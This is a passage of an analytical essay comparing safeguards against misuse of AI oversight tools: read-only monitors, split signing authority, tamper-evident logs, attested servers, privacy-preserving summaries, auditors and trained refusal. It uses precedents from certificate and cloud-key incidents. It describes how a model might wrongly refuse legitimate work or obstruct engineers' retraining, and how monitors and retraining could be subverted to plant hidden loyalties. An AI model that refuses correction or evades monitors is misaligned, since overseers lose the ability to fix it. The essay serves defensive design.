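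A more worrying failure was in how the logs were monitored. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian authority, issued twelve unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address that belongs to the internet company Cloudflare. Fina said they were for internal tests. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare, which runs a log and sells alerts about such certificates, didn't notice until September 2025. It then misfiled the first two reports it received. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) admits that its system didn't send alerts for certificates of this type and that the company received too many alerts to review by hand. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates in an attack.

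Customers who hire a monitoring service have a related problem, because when the service reports no problems, it might mean that there are none or that the service isn't checking. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) analyses a variant in which receipts make it possible to tell the difference. Customers can also hire several monitors and compare their results.

The logs also can't show whether somebody has stolen the private key behind a properly issued certificate. In *Private Key Leaks*, Ferry and Valadon (2026) matched keys leaked on public code-sharing sites to 2,622 certificates that were still valid. An attacker with any of those keys could have impersonated a website.

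Certificate Transparency is closer to an oversight hook than the root key is, because it lets people watch the authorities. Everyone can read the logs, so reading them gives nobody special power over anyone else. People do use the logs for other purposes, and attackers can watch them for new websites that the owner hasn't finished securing, but this misuse is far from control. The design works only because certificates are public. An AI company can't publish its users' conversations so that everyone can check who has been reading them.

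### The key that Microsoft lost

In May 2023, hackers whom the US government links to China began reading email using a key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The key signed login tokens, small files that prove to an email service that a user has logged in. The hackers used it to forge their own tokens.

The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, and Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021. But Microsoft missed that date, and a software flaw made business accounts accept the key too. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 MEO Intrusion* (2024), an official US inquiry, the key gave access to "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world". The hackers got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and into 503 related personal accounts, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

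The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the break-in. Its staff had written an alert based on a mailbox-access log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium service. Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the hackers had obtained the key, but still didn't have an answer by the time the board finished its report. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that other cloud companies had controls Microsoft lacked.

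A login service has to sign tokens around the clock, so Microsoft could not reasonably hold a ceremony for each one. The DNS also needs frequent signatures, and it uses two levels of keys. Verisign signs routine changes with an everyday key that it replaces about every three months, while the root key stays in its safe. Microsoft's key was also an everyday key, but it stayed in use for seven years.

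AI hooks need fast access for routine use and a slower process for changes. A monitor checks conversations all day, so its credentials will be in constant use and should expire quickly. Permission to retrain the monitor to look for something else is needed far less often, so a company could require something like a formal ceremony to use it.

### Monitors with no way to write

The simplest safeguard is to let a monitor read the model but not change it. The server sends probe scores to a separate machine that has no connection back to the model. Some military networks and power plants enforce this kind of one-way flow with a data diode, a link that can physically carry data in only one direction. Someone who takes over the monitoring machine can then see the scores but can't steer the model.

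This blocks tampering by the holder or an intruder, but only through that machine. It doesn't stop either of them from reading what they shouldn't, which was the main form of abuse in the surveillance records. It also makes the monitor less useful, because a person or another system has to act when the probe detects a dangerous request. Claude Gov's built-in monitor is an example. It scores prompts but can't block them, though no one has published tests of how well this separation resists an attacker.

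Some proposals would instead let the holder of a hook do more. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, want developers to build models whose internal workings outsiders can audit. Their design has "audit hooks" that keep unalterable records, but it also makes the model's internal circuits easy to edit, so that a company can remove a bias without redeploying the model. This would make faults easier to fix and would also build read and write access into the same model. Their position paper doesn't test who could misuse the edits. A developer could keep the auditing features and allow editing only on a copy of the model that serves no users.

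### Several people to approve a change

xAI already had a review process for Grok's system prompt when somebody bypassed it in May 2025. A stronger version would put the rule in the server, which would refuse to load a new prompt, probe or set of weights unless several people had signed it with their own keys. As the earlier arithmetic showed, this greatly reduces the risk from one corrupt employee or one stolen account, unless something compromises all the signers at once. A chief executive who can dismiss every signer is one such shared risk, so at least one should work for somebody else.

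Changes can usually wait a day for signatures, but an emergency shutdown can't. A company could let a single duty officer halt a model at once and require several people to confirm the halt within, say, an hour. It would then have to decide what happens if nobody confirms. If the model restarts by default, an attacker who keeps the signers offline can bring back a dangerous system. If it stays off, one person can shut down a service that hospitals depend on.

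The better default probably depends on the model. Leaving an internal research job switched off delays the company's work but harms few outsiders, so it should stay off. For a public service that many people depend on, the company could instead switch to an older model that has caused no trouble.

The root key is a long-running test of split authority in general. AI companies don't appear to have published a comparable record for their own systems, so outsiders can't tell how often a second signer refuses or signs without checking.

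### Logs of who used the hook

An AI company could log every use of a hook much as web certificates are logged. Each entry would record who searched which conversations, why, and who approved it. The company would publish only the combined fingerprint R each day and show the entries themselves to auditors. If an executive later deleted an embarrassing search, the log would no longer match the published fingerprints.

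This adds very little delay, since a log can issue a receipt almost immediately. But it protects only the entries that reach the log. The FBI's filter tool escaped review because the system never treated its use as a search, and cryptography would not have helped with that. Browsers solve this problem for certificates by rejecting any that lack a timestamp. An AI company could similarly encrypt stored conversations and have the server release a decryption key only in exchange for a log receipt. Green and colleagues' abuse-resistant system for police applies the same principle to warrants.

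A log doesn't prevent the first misuse by a holder or an intruder, but it helps somebody discover it later. The Cloudflare case shows that discovery could take a long time. The company could test its reviewers by planting fake suspicious searches and measuring how many they find.

### Servers that prove what they run

Permissions and logs depend on the software that enforces them, and the company that runs the software can normally replace it. In 2024 Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, a system designed to address this problem for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone.

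Before sending a request, the phone verifies which software the server is running. A chip in the server signs a fingerprint of the software, and the phone checks that the fingerprint appears in a public log that Apple can add to but not alter. If it does, the phone encrypts the request with keys that belong to approved servers. The software is designed to discard the request after answering, and Apple's administrators have no tool for inspecting the software while it runs. The request also travels through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address and makes it hard to direct one person's requests to a compromised server.

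Apple's design is probably the best technical protection against misuse by the holder, because an employee who wanted to read conversations would have to publish altered software in a log that outsiders inspect. It also keeps no archive of requests that an intruder could steal. Apple publishes the software and has offered rewards of up to $1 million for serious flaws.

The guarantee still depends on the chips, which Apple designs itself. An attack called TEE.fail, published in October 2025, used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secrets from protected Intel and AMD server systems. It didn't involve Apple's chips, and it required physical access to the machine. The company that owns a data centre always has that access, so the result matters more for misuse by the holder than for remote hacking.

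Servers like these also hinder oversight, because Apple can't investigate a pattern of dangerous requests that it never sees. A developer worried about bioweapons could run a probe inside the sealed software and let out only the alarms, with the probe's fingerprint in the public log. Anyone could then see if the company replaced the probe, though not what the new one looked for. Publishing the probe would reveal that, but it would also help attackers practise against it. Letting a few outside auditors examine the probe in private seems a reasonable compromise.

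### Summaries that hide individuals

Analysts can answer some questions about how people use a chatbot without reading anyone's conversations. Anthropic's Clio, first described in 2024, has Claude summarise each conversation without identifying details. It then groups similar summaries, writes a description of each group and discards groups with too few users. Claude then checks the descriptions for private information. An analyst can see, for example, that many people ask for help with tax forms, but not who they are.

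In Anthropic's tests on about 20,000 synthetic conversations in several languages, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. The company used it to find a network of accounts producing spam. Since 2025, Anthropic has also used Clio regularly to study how people use Claude at work.

Clio protects users against a curious analyst, because the analyst never opens a conversation. It gives less protection against anyone who can reach the original conversations, which Anthropic still stores. Because Clio hides individuals, it is also a poor tool for enforcement, and Anthropic accepts that acting on its findings may require staff to review a particular account. The company's nightly system for flagging misuse looks at individual organisations, which Clio can't do.

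Group summaries can also be sensitive, even without names. A government might be interested to learn that hundreds of people in one city had asked how to organise a strike.

### Outside auditors

On 3 December 2026 the White House said that six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Reuters (December 2026), in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", adds that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. That deadline is a month after the companies are supposed to have chosen their auditors.

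Auditors could help catch misuse by a hook's holder if they checked how staff use the hook. Suppose they examine a random 5% of all searches and recognise every improper one. They would have only a 5% chance of catching an employee who looked up a former partner once, but a 92% chance of catching at least one of 50 improper searches, since 0.95^50 is about 0.08. They would be much better at finding an organised trade like the one at Telecom Italia than an isolated improper search. They might also find security weaknesses before an intruder did.

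All of this assumes that the searches are logged and that the auditors want to find problems. A company that pays its own auditor may prefer one who finds little. Sengupta and colleagues warn of "explanation theater", meaning persuasive but wrong accounts of a model's internal workings. An auditor who relied on such an account might approve a model with a hidden loyalty. The White House arrangement is voluntary and too new to have produced any results.

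### Models that refuse their own maker

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a document describing the values the company wants the model to have. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the many hands that a power grab has traditionally needed, and to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

A model that declines to do the work could help against all three routes, whether the person asking is an executive, a thief with stolen weights or an official with an unlawful order. This design causes no slowdown when it works properly, but the model may wrongly refuse legitimate jobs for armies, police forces or political campaigns.

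The main objection is that a model trained to judge its maker might judge wrongly. Engineers who discovered a dangerous flaw would want to retrain the model quickly. If it mistook them for conspirators and refused, it would obstruct the people best placed to correct it. An attacker might cause this deliberately by feeding the model false evidence that its overseers were conspiring.

The constitution allows Claude to decline to take part, but not to lie to its overseers, sabotage their work, or try to escape retraining or shutdown. If Claude has strong evidence that somebody has stolen its weights, it should stop helping and become passive. Because it doesn't resist even then, engineers can still correct it if it has misjudged them.

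This answer seems right, but it gives up much of the protection. A model that accepts retraining also accepts it from a conspirator, who could plant a new loyalty as Lamerton and Roger did. Someone with write access might not need to retrain it, because steering can also make a model refuse less. Trained refusal is therefore most useful against people who can only send the model instructions. To make it restrain senior staff too, a company would need to split the authority to retrain the model.

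The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Test scenarios can measure how often a model refuses to help with an obvious coup, but they are weaker evidence of how it would respond to a real one, which might be split into thousands of harmless-looking tasks.

### Why government orders are the hardest to block

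| Safeguard | Holder misuse | Outside takeover | Compelled use | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only monitoring | Stops tampering through the monitor, not snooping | Same | Little help | No automatic blocking | In use, few public tests |
| Split authority | Strong against one person | Strong against one stolen account | Weak if one government can order every signer | Delay | 16 years with the root key |
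| Tamper-evident log | Exposes logged misuse afterwards | Exposes logged use afterwards | Records orders, but they may stay secret | Somebody has to read it | Good record for certificates |
| Verifiable server software | Strong, except against physical attacks | Fairly strong | Makes secret changes harder | Much less monitoring | Open to inspection, attacks on similar hardware |
| Group summaries | Limits what analysts see | Little help if the originals remain | Little help if the originals remain | Misses individual offenders | Accurate on synthetic data |
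| Outside auditors | Good against repeated misuse | May find weaknesses | Little help | Money, and more people with access | None yet under the 2026 commitments |
| Trained refusal | Helps against instructions, not retraining | Same | Same | Some wrong refusals | Weak evidence about real cases |
| Absent capability | Strong | Strong | Strong until the state orders somebody to build it | Loses that form of oversight | Worked for some OpenAI customers |

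The safeguards do worst in the column for compelled use. Most of them require somebody's agreement, and a court can order that person to agree. Honest keyholders may well obey such an order, even if they would never help a thief.

Governments can also demand secrecy. In 2023 the administrator of jabber.ru, a Russian messaging service that had moved its servers to Germany to avoid surveillance at home, discovered that somebody had been intercepting its users' messages for up to six months. The interception came to light only because whoever ran it forgot to renew a certificate. The Record's *Alleged covert wiretap on Russian messaging service blown by expired TLS certificate* reports that researchers suspected a lawful order to the two hosting companies. Neither the companies nor the German government had confirmed this when the article appeared. If the researchers were right, the companies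 could not warn the service.

Spreading a safeguard across several countries gives some protection against any one government. DigiCert argues in *How it works* that no single government action can remove the evidence of a certificate from every log. The signers for an AI model could likewise live in different countries, so that no one court could command enough of them. But a government can still threaten to ban the product or fine the company, and the signers might then comply without a court order.

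The most reliable defence is for the company not to have the data or access the government wants. The court's preservation order didn't affect OpenAI's zero-retention customers because OpenAI didn't store their data. Similarly, a shutdown order wouldn't affect the Pentagon's copies of Claude if Anthropic really can't reach them.

A government can respond by ordering the company to build the missing capability, as Britain did with Apple's encrypted backups. But that order takes longer to carry out than an order to use an existing capability. It requires engineers, who may object or talk to the press, and the delay gives the company time to go to court.

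Leaving out a capability also gives up the oversight it would have provided. A company can limit this loss by leaving out only what its oversight doesn't need. For example, it could run a probe that detects cyberattacks, stores nothing about other conversations and can't accept a new target without a signed software release. An official who wanted a list of dissidents would then have to order a new probe and get several people to sign the release.
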